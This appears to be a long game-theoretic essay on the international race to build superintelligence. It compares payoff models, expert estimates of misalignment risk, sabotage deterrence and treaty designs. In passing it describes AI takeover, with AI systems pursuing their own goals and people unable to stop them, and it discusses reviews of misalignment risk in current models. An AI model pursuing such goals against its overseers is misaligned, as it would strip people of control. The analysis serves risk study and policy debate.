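Crossing the threshold makes mutual restraint stable, but not necessarily likely. When W equals L, a state should hold back only if its confidence that its rival will do the same exceeds (1 − p)W/(pD). If D is 9W, a state must be more than 81% sure of its rival at a 12% risk of misalignment, 44% sure at 20%, and 11% sure at 50%. A government that thinks the risk is just above the threshold will therefore still race if it has ordinary doubts about its rival.

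Raising p never turns the game into chicken in this model, because a second racer adds no danger. In Jervis's terms, higher odds remove the offensive incentive to race but leave the defensive one.

### When developers choose the odds

Papenhausen treats p as a fact about the technology, but it partly depends on the precautions developers take. Precautions slow developers down, so a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) contains the best-known model of this trade-off between safety and speed.

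Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between the two teams if another team wins safely. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, the largest possible lead in capability is worth as much as dropping every precaution.

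Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Each extra win is worth the safety level multiplied by the enmity. On the other hand, the team's system is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

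safety = μ / (enmity × n),

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and the safety of its system depends on its lead. The second team can overtake only by cutting its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in capability. That is worth doing as long as the leader's safety level multiplied by the enmity is larger than the gap. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to the gap divided by the enmity, at which point the second team no longer gains by overtaking. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's system has a 30% chance of being safe. If the gap is zero, neither team takes any precautions and disaster is certain.

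The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. Making capability more important also makes it safer. With two teams at an enmity of 1, doubling μ, the importance of capability, lowers the risk from 67% to 33% if teams know only their own capability and to 42% if they know everyone's. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own.

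Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team takes more risks if it knows it is weak, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Tan's warning about monitoring near the end of a race therefore applies here. Inspectors who reveal how close the two sides are, as well as whether each is complying with a treaty, could make the race more reckless if the treaty fails.

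Chicken is possible when all the danger comes from rivalry, as it does here, because a team with no competitors would have no reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues don't let a team quit, but that option is easy to add. Take two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ and enmity both at 0.5. If both compete, each chooses a safety level of one half and can expect 0.375. A team that quits gets 0.5, because its rival can then take every precaution. Each team would therefore rather quit than have both compete, but would most like its rival to quit. If each also ranks a world without the technology between its own safe win and its rival's, the game is chicken.

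If the enmity is 1 instead, the safety level falls to one quarter. Competing is now worth 0.125 and quitting is worth nothing, so both keep competing. Neither would quit to avoid the resulting 75% chance of disaster, although each side in the less hostile pair would quit to avoid a 50% chance. Greater enmity here raises the odds of disaster and also makes quitting less acceptable, so we can't tell which game is being played from high odds alone.

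### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues reduce the choice of safety to two options. Pausing makes a state's system perfectly safe, while racing improves its chance of winning but carries the 15% risk. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight lead is nearly decisive.

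A state that races against a paused rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is the risk it accepts divided by σ. If it accepts a 15% risk and σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, which multiplies its odds by about 4.5, so it wins 82% of the time against an evenly matched rival.

A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both states C. In the winner-takes-all case, a safe loss is worth 0. Let s be the racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe (0.85), v the size of the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes all) and y the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds. A state pauses in answer to a pause if

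C > v·y·(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and pauses in answer to a racer if

C > s·v·y·(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For evenly matched states y is one half. The first threshold is then 0.5 × 0.777/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 0.85 × 0.5 × 3.48/0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. Working out the four payoffs directly gives the same switches:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
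| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues name the possible results after their stable outcomes. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is a race, as in the prisoner's dilemma, though this result also includes pairs of states with different rankings. "Trust" is the trust dilemma, and in "Safe Harmony" pausing is rational for both states.

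The fourth world, "Subversion", requires a gap between the states. Suppose that σ is still 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so it wins 88% of the time when both make the same choice. Both states then race when C is below about 1.4, and both pause when it is above about 3.6. In between, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is willing to pause because it still wins 62% of the time, while racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced. With these settings, Trust disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13.

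The algebra shows why none of the four worlds is chicken. Let X be the fraction in the first threshold, which is then X − 1. Since e^B − 1 equals e^B(1 − e^(−B)), the second threshold is s·e^B·X − 1. A state in chicken races against a paused rival, so C must be below the first threshold, and pauses against a racing one, so C must be above the second. Both conditions can hold only if s·e^B is less than 1. But then e^(−B) is greater than s, so 1 − e^(−B) is smaller than 1 − s, and X is smaller than v·y. Since v·y can't exceed 1, the first threshold is below zero, and no positive C can be below it.

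If s·e^B is less than 1, a state that races alone gains so little speed that it is less likely to win safely than if it had paused. It then has no temptation to race, so the game can't be chicken. At the values Roussel and colleagues use, s·e^B is about 3.8. It would fall below 1 only if σ were above about 0.92, more than nine times the value they use.

### What a higher risk does

The 15% risk is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues chose it because forecasts of human extinction often have medians near 5%, while between 38% and 51% of the researchers in a large survey see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. An earlier survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Those surveys did not ask about a state that races while its rival pauses. The formulas accept other values, though, and for two evenly matched states with σ at 0.1 they give:

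| Risk a racer accepts | Chance that a lone racer wins | A state pauses if its rival pauses when C exceeds | A state pauses if its rival races when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

As the risk of misalignment rises, states become more willing to join a mutual pause and less willing to pause alone. At a 30% risk, a state that pauses alone almost always loses to a racing rival and barely reduces the danger. A higher risk therefore widens the range of conditions in which the game is a trust dilemma.

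This matters for the argument that a moratorium is becoming more realistic. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 as evidence that people now see uncontrolled superintelligence as more harmful. But people may be more worried because they think a catastrophe would be worse, or because they think it is more likely. Expecting a worse catastrophe makes a state more willing to pause even if its rival keeps racing, while thinking one is more likely makes it less willing, at least when the extra risk also comes with extra speed.

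With σ at 0.1, the first threshold approaches 4 as the risk falls towards zero, but never exceeds it. A state that puts C above 4 will therefore match its rival's pause however small the risk, because taking a small risk gains it only a little speed. On the scale of the five-number model, where mutual restraint counts as 0, a C of 4 is the same as a D of 9W. At that ratio, Papenhausen puts the crossover at 10%. Two evenly matched states with this ratio and a 5% risk are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma in the five-number model, but want a mutual pause in the other.

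The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a state gains by racing. In Papenhausen's model, a lone racer always reaches superintelligence first, whether the risk is 1% or 40%. That is reasonable if the rival has stopped completely. In the other model, the rival that holds back keeps building carefully and may still win, so a slightly reckless state gains only a slightly better chance of winning. The odds of misalignment at which states would hold back therefore depend on what a treaty would stop. States have less to gain from cheating on a treaty that lets both sides continue at a safe pace than on one that halts all work.

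### What the odds might be

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience of a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

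If D is 9W, the median answer is below Papenhausen's 10% crossover and the mean is above it. The mean is the better guide for a government that trusts all the respondents equally, because the payoff from racing alone falls linearly as the risk rises, so a few very high estimates count in proportion to their size.

Prominent individuals disagree far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%, and an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of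 extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Papenhausen's formula turns each estimate into the ratio of D to W above which a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone:

| Estimate | Probability | Restraint is stable if D is more than |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | about 0% | no ratio is enough |
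| Median researcher in the 2023 survey | 5% | 19W |
| Hinton | 10% | 9W |
| Mean of the 2023 survey | 16.2% | 5.2W |
| Bengio | 20% | 4W |
| Amodei, upper end | 25% | 3W |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | 0.01W |

If a state thinks a catastrophe would be five times as bad as dominance would be good, the game it is in depends on whose estimate of the odds it accepts. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if it accepts Hinton's and a trust dilemma if it accepts Bengio's.

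The numbers also measure different things. The models require the risk of ruin if someone builds superintelligence, whereas the survey covers every way AI might ruin humanity and doesn't assume that anyone builds it. If a researcher answers 5% but thinks there is only an even chance that anyone will build superintelligence, the implied risk if someone does is 10%, provided all the danger comes from superintelligence.

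Studies of existing systems don't establish the odds of misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice in the models it covered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

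In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged the risk low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will disappear as models approach superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, comes closer to giving the number used in the models because he estimates how the risk changes with speed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports from his Toronto lectures that by a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel,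 2026), he said the risk of this within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly more than 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as expecting a 50% chance of disaster if they go as fast as they can.

Suppose a careful race carries a 10% risk, a reckless one carries a 50% risk, and W equals L. If a state racing alone would be careful and two rivals would be reckless, p1 is 10% and p2 is 50%, and the race is chicken when D is between 2.25W and 9W. If a lone racer would be just as reckless because its own companies compete with one another, both risks are 50% and the race is a trust dilemma when D is above W. Christiano's figures fit either game because they describe how fast developers go, not how many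 states are racing.

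## How much does the prize of dominance matter?

A government can have little wish to run the world and still dread a world run by its rival. Most of the worked examples so far leave out this difference by giving W and L the same size, which makes dominating a rival exactly as good as being dominated is bad. Talk of "winning" the race also obscures this difference.

If the rival holds back, it won't dominate anyone, so only W can tempt a state to race. If the rival races, L matters too. Collecting the terms in the condition for S to be above P gives

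(p2 − p1)D > [(1 − p1) − (1 − p2)/2]L + [(1 − p2)/2]W.

The weight on L is larger than the weight on W, and the difference is exactly the added risk, p2 − p1. Take the case in which p1 is 5%, p2 is 20% and D is 10. The condition becomes 1.5 > 0.55L + 0.4W. With W at 1, it holds until L reaches 2:

| L (W = 1, D = 10) | T | R | P | S | Game | Chance that each state races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
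| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.80 | −0.98 | Chicken | 35% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.45 | Chicken | 45% |
| 1.9 | 0.45 | 0 | −2.36 | −2.31 | Chicken | 89% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 | −2.80 | −3.35 | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% |

The percentages for chicken come from the mixed equilibrium. T is the same in every row, but as the fear of domination grows, both states go from racing about a third of the time to always racing.

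The prize itself can be barely worth having. If W is only 0.6, racing alone brings a state 0.07, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma once L is above about 2.3. There is a limit, though. When W falls below about 0.53, T drops below R, whatever the value of L:

| D = 10, p1 = 5%, p2 = 20% | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| W = 0.4 | Harmony | Trust dilemma |
| W = 0.6 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |

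A government that talks only about the danger of losing could therefore be in either game in the right-hand column. Inspectors may be enough to keep it to a treaty if it has no ambitions of its own, but if it has modest ambitions, the treaty also needs penalties.

### Would a lead become dominance?

The size of L depends on what a rival could do with a lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower improvement of AI models, but says companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He agrees with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that the Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate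 democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The argument about military domination concerns L, while the argument about alignment risk concerns p1, the risk when only one state races. A higher p1 can change the game even if the fear of domination is no greater than usual. With W and L both at 1, the worked case is chicken. But suppose a state thinks its rival racing alone would carry a risk above about 11%, instead of 5%, while both racing would still carry 20%. That state does better to join the race, so the game is no longer chicken.

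Neither of Amodei's reasons concerns what the United States would gain by dominating China. His plan ends with an attempt to coordinate globally, including with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with due regard for the difficulty of verifying compliance. His position therefore fits a trust dilemma as well as it fits a prisoner's dilemma.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. China could have the stronger robotics industry while an American company has the best model, and a lead on a benchmark could vanish with the next release. He thinks a lead would matter if Chinese systems could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect,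 counter or recover from. But a better model does not supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained units that drones also need.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. Amodei partly avoids this contradiction because he predicts domination only if the Chinese projects don't produce misaligned AI. The five-number model includes the same condition by multiplying L by 1 − p1.

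Much of the dispute is about whether dominance comes from reaching a certain level of AI or from being far enough ahead of rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may come from being far enough ahead. For example, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They doubt that anyone will get that far ahead, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. A laggard can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. They rate AI companies' security in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced states.

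The obvious reply is that AI could start improving itself and turn a small lead into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI can't use its lead. If they are right, the expected gain from winning is lower, but a large gap is no less likely. Their case for small gaps is also harder to make than it was in 2025. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors.

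Even a large lead might not overcome nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence will not enable a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. Nobody could test either in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage still could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, L is well short of conquest for China and the United States. A government that acted on Aschenbrenner's belief that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's arsenal would risk nuclear retaliation against its cities if the untested plan failed.

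Power short of total dominance often doesn't give a state what it wants. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that to gain wealth, power and influence from artificial general intelligence, a state would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that this could sometimes be unworkable.

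Doubts of this kind lower W and L together, but not necessarily D. As Mateusz notes, an AI system might be able to take over or destabilize civilization without being a reliable tool for reordering world politics in one country's favour. Suppose a lead becomes dominance with probability d and otherwise changes nothing. With W at 1, L at 3, D at 10 and the same risks as before, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if d is above about 73%, chicken if it is between 53% and 73%, and harmony below that. If a lone racer creates most of the danger, with p1 at 10%, p2 at 15% and D at 5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if d is above about 56%, a trust dilemma if it is between about 14% and 56%, and harmony below that.

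*Against racing to AGI* captures only half of this effect, because its doubts about decisive advantage lower T, the payoff for racing while the rival holds back, but do not raise S, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. Yet in a footnote Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that without a decisive advantage, losing "loses much of its anticipated horror", because the winner could not dominate other nations, which might catch up. They later raise R, the payoff when both hold back, from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces their trust dilemma. If S also rose above P, the payoff when both race, which they set at 1, the game would be harmony, and each state would do best to hold back even if it did not trust its rival.

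But governments act on what they believe, so Fearon's argument changes the game only if leaders accept it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible.

States can also make a lead less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its resilience and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who is ahead. In the model, such defences lower L for the state that builds them and W for its rival. They could therefore reduce both the fear that drives the builder to race and the temptation that drives its rival.

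### What second place is worth

A state that comes second may even gain. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues give the second country a positive payoff, B, because it can adopt the technology once the other has built it. What matters is A − B, the gap between first and second place. With A at 10 and x, the chance that a slower country wins, at 0.3, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost c exceeds 0.2(10 − B):

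| Payoff for coming second (B) | Prisoner's dilemma if c is below | Above that |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4 | Trust dilemma |
| 2 | 1.6 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 1 | Trust dilemma |
| 12 | never | Harmony at any positive c |

The first row departs from the RAND assumptions by treating second place as a loss, as it would be if the winner dominated. The last row treats second place as better than first. Abraham and colleagues call a second-mover advantage plausible and say that it would change the game. By their formulas, restraint would then be each country's best response whatever the other does, because each would rather let the other build.

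Fear of losing matters more in the RAND model than in the five-number model, where L never affects the choice between T and R. In the RAND model, a lower B strengthens the temptation to accelerate against a country that is holding back, because somebody always builds artificial general intelligence, even if both countries go slowly. A country that keeps to a truce still has a 50% chance of coming second, and it can reduce that chance by cheating.

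Which model applies depends on whether the truce halts work on superintelligence or only slows it. If both states halt, neither has to fear losing while the halt lasts. If both merely slow down, L gives each a reason to race whether or not the other keeps the truce. Amodei proposes a slowdown, and says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. A slowdown would leave more danger of being overtaken than a halt, so it would need closer inspection of how fast each side was moving.

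Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on building the most advanced models while China focuses on spreading them through its economy. A country that is good at adoption loses less by coming second. CNAS similarly advises Washington to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal artificial general intelligence if China gets it first. That would work only if the theft came before China had used its lead to prevent it. A country may have years to catch up in chips, factories and commercial software, but it would have no time to catch up if its rival gained a weapon that disarmed it.

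### How sabotage changes the payoffs

A state that expects to lose the race could sabotage the leader's project instead of trying to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this, called mutual assured AI malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this theory, no state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, by means that range from covertly degrading training runs to physically damaging data centres. The threat lowers T, since a lone racer risks losing its project and perhaps starting a wider conflict. It also raises S, since a state that holds back is no longer helpless.

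How far each payoff moves depends on what an attack costs. Return to the prisoner's dilemma in which W is 1, L is 3 and D is 10, and suppose that a restrained state can attack a lone racer. The attack works 40% of the time and restores the situation before the race. It also costs each side e, through damage and retaliation, whether it works or not. T becomes 0.27 − e and S becomes −2.01 − e, while R stays at 0 and P at −2.80:

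| Cost of an attack to each side (e) | T | S | Would the restrained state attack? | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | −2.11 | Yes | Chicken |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −2.51 | Yes | Harmony |
| 1 | −0.73 | −3.01 | Yes | Trust dilemma |
| 2 | 0.45 | −3.35 | No | Prisoner's dilemma |

An attack that does little harm protects the victim but doesn't deter the racer, who still expects to come out ahead. If the harm is 2, the victim would lose more than it gained by attacking, so the threat is empty and the original game returns. Deterrence works best in between, when an attack would hurt enough to put off the racer but not so much that the victim would rather give in.

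*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, places the real world near the last row. It argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to get harder as governments guard their projects more closely and use AI to fix security flaws. Deterrence might then depend on missile strikes alone, and a state could fire on the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the right one.

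They also doubt that the threat could stop progress for good. Work on better algorithms and chips doesn't need one large site, so a state could eventually pass the current frontier without a data centre big enough to target. Still, they think a delay could be useful if governments used it to work on safety, and they remain undecided about whether to pursue deterrence.

Sabotage can deter racing only if it falls on states that race and spares those that hold back. In the one-round model by Root, both countries sabotage each other in equilibrium. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does has nothing to gain by holding back, because sabotage then lowers R along with T. Covert attacks make this worse, because a government whose training run fails may not know whether its rival caused the failure, and so cannot tell whether holding back spared it from sabotage.

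The threat can also make a lead dangerous for the leader. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became durable. Katzke and Futerman count this kind of attack among the reasons to prefer a truce. To the extent that such an attack is likely, a larger American lead lowers the American payoff from racing alone.

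### Sharing the prize

If fear of losing drives the race, a state could try to make losing less frightening, for example through Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. A binding promise to share would lower both W for the winner and L for the loser. In the prisoner's dilemma with W at 1 and L at 3, cutting both by a third turns the game into chicken, and cutting both by half turns it into harmony.

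A promise to share would be hard to make binding. A state with a permanent lead could break its word and nobody could punish it, so a cautious rival would give the offer little weight. Sharing could also make the race safer, since teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues take more precautions when they mind losing less. But a safer race is more attractive to join. If halving W and L also brought p2 below 15%, S would fall back below P, and the result would be a trust dilemma instead of harmony.

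States could instead share the technology as they develop it. The Lawfare article that favours a truce between closely matched rivals argues that cooperation could help both superpowers obtain transformative AI at around the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. If only states that keep to the agreement receive the benefits, sharing raises R and leaves S and P unchanged. If those benefits were worth more than 0.45 to each state, the prisoner's dilemma in the first table would become a trust dilemma, and the chicken rows would become harmony. A state that cheated would then lose benefits it already had, and neither side would have to rely on a victor's generosity.

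But this gives both states powerful systems, so it is attractive only if each can keep its own under control. The two governments would also have to agree on the shares. Salib predicts that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently second, which in these terms is a claim about R. A truce that froze the gap would impose part of L on the state in second place, so the more that state feared domination, the less the truce would be worth to it.

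## Do the leader and the laggard face the same game, and does it last?

Rivals argue over shares because one of them is ahead, and being ahead changes more than the terms of a truce. Take the five-number model with W and L both at 1 and risks of 5% for one racer and 20% for two. Suppose that the leader wins 80% of the time when both race. T, R and S are the same for both states, because a lone racer still wins whoever it is. P, however, is higher for the leader:

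| D | T | R | S | P for the leader | Leader's game | P for the laggard | Laggard's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.28 | Deadlock | −0.68 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.72 | Prisoner's dilemma | −1.68 | Chicken |
| 12 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.55 | −1.92 | Chicken | −2.88 | Chicken |

In a footnote to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Papenhausen mentions the first row's pattern, in which the favourite can be in deadlock at low odds of catastrophe while its rival is not. In the second row, the laggard gives way, so only the leader races and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Two equal states would both race at a D of 6, with a 20% chance.

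This reverses the usual expectation that a leader can afford restraint while a laggard gambles. In the five-number model, holding back means stopping, so a leader that holds back throws away its lead. Suppose instead that a restrained state keeps building carefully. The leader wins 80% of the time if both choose the same pace, 97% if it alone races, and still 70% if only the laggard races. The risks are unchanged and D is 2. Mutual restraint is no longer worth 0, because somebody still wins:

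| D = 2 | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Chicken |
| Laggard | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.99 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Now the laggard races and the leader holds back, as in the world Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. So which state gives way depends partly on whether restraint means halting or slowing down.

### When only one state would rather give way

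Suppose that state A ranks S above P, and state B ranks P above S. What they do then depends on how each compares T with R:

| | B ranks T above R (prisoner's dilemma or deadlock) | B ranks R above T (trust dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| A ranks T above R (chicken) | B races, A restrains | No stable pair of choices |
| A ranks R above T (harmony) | B races, A restrains | Both restrain |

The top right cell is unusual because B wants to do what A does, while A wants to do the opposite of what B does. If both restrain, A is tempted to race. B then races too, which frightens A into holding back, and B returns to restraint. If the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst, the only equilibrium has each state racing half the time. Real governments might alternate between crash programmes and truces without either side acting in bad faith.

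The outlook is better in the bottom right cell, because if one state will hold back whatever happens, a wary rival will hold back too.

Treaties also work differently when the two sides' rankings differ. In the example where restraint means slowing down, a truce would raise the leader's payoff from 0.28 to 0.60 but lower the laggard's from −0.48 to −0.60. To make both better off, the leader would have to offer the laggard something worth between 0.12 and 0.32. The laggard could credibly threaten to race if the leader then cheated. The leader would not want to race in response to cheating by the laggard, but it could stop providing what it had promised. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The pact can enforce itself, but when the rewards of pre-eminence are high,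 whether it can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

### When a laggard gambles

A laggard that would otherwise give way may also race if it fears losing more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when this happens. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology first. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level by chance each period. It can wait, or deploy a version no more powerful than its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. At level 3, the technology is safe and certain to work.

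A disaster costs each state 1, and losing costs e, which measures the enmity between them and is always less than 1. Consider a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. Let k be the chance that an early attempt settles the race, by victory or disaster, and d the chance that it causes a disaster. The attempt pays if

k × e > d.

If d is 11%, as in one of the model's examples, a laggard gambles once k exceeds about 18% at an enmity of 0.6, or about 37% at an enmity of 0.3. A state that is level with its rival has an even chance of winning if it waits, so it gambles only if k × e/2 exceeds d. For the same d and enmity, its threshold for k is twice as high. It can also match the laggard's power with technology it understands better, which makes d smaller.

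In these calculations, a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, the laggard cuts corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. A leader facing such a laggard may take more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

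Enmity is the exception to these reversals. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, raising it never makes the race safer. The effects of a laggard's position are less predictable. American chip controls, for instance, could leave China too far behind to try, or close enough that gambling is its best chance. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could sometimes make the world safer by helping either side, but they think reducing enmity may work better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a laboratory study in which competitive pressure encouraged unsafe choices even among players with no general taste for risk.

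### When capability outruns safety

A state's ranking of the outcomes can also change while its position in the race stays the same, because the danger depends on how far AI capabilities exceed the means to control them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, the safety threshold advances at a fixed fraction of a firm's maximum speed of AI development, and going past it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

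A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. Suppose for simplicity that disaster arrives at a constant rate h, called the hazard, beyond the threshold. Two firms level at the threshold can either race or keep pace with safety. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − v)(α − β), so they prefer that both keep pace with safety when h is larger than that.

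But a firm whose rival will race regardless loses more by slowing down, because the rival does not slow down in return. Its profits grow more slowly by (1 − v)α. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until h exceeds this larger amount. With α at 2 and β at 1, the ranges are:

| Speed of safety progress (v) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pacing both are | Only pacing is an equilibrium |
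|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | h below 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.6 | above 1.6 |
| 0.5 | h below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | above 1 |
| 0.9 | h below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

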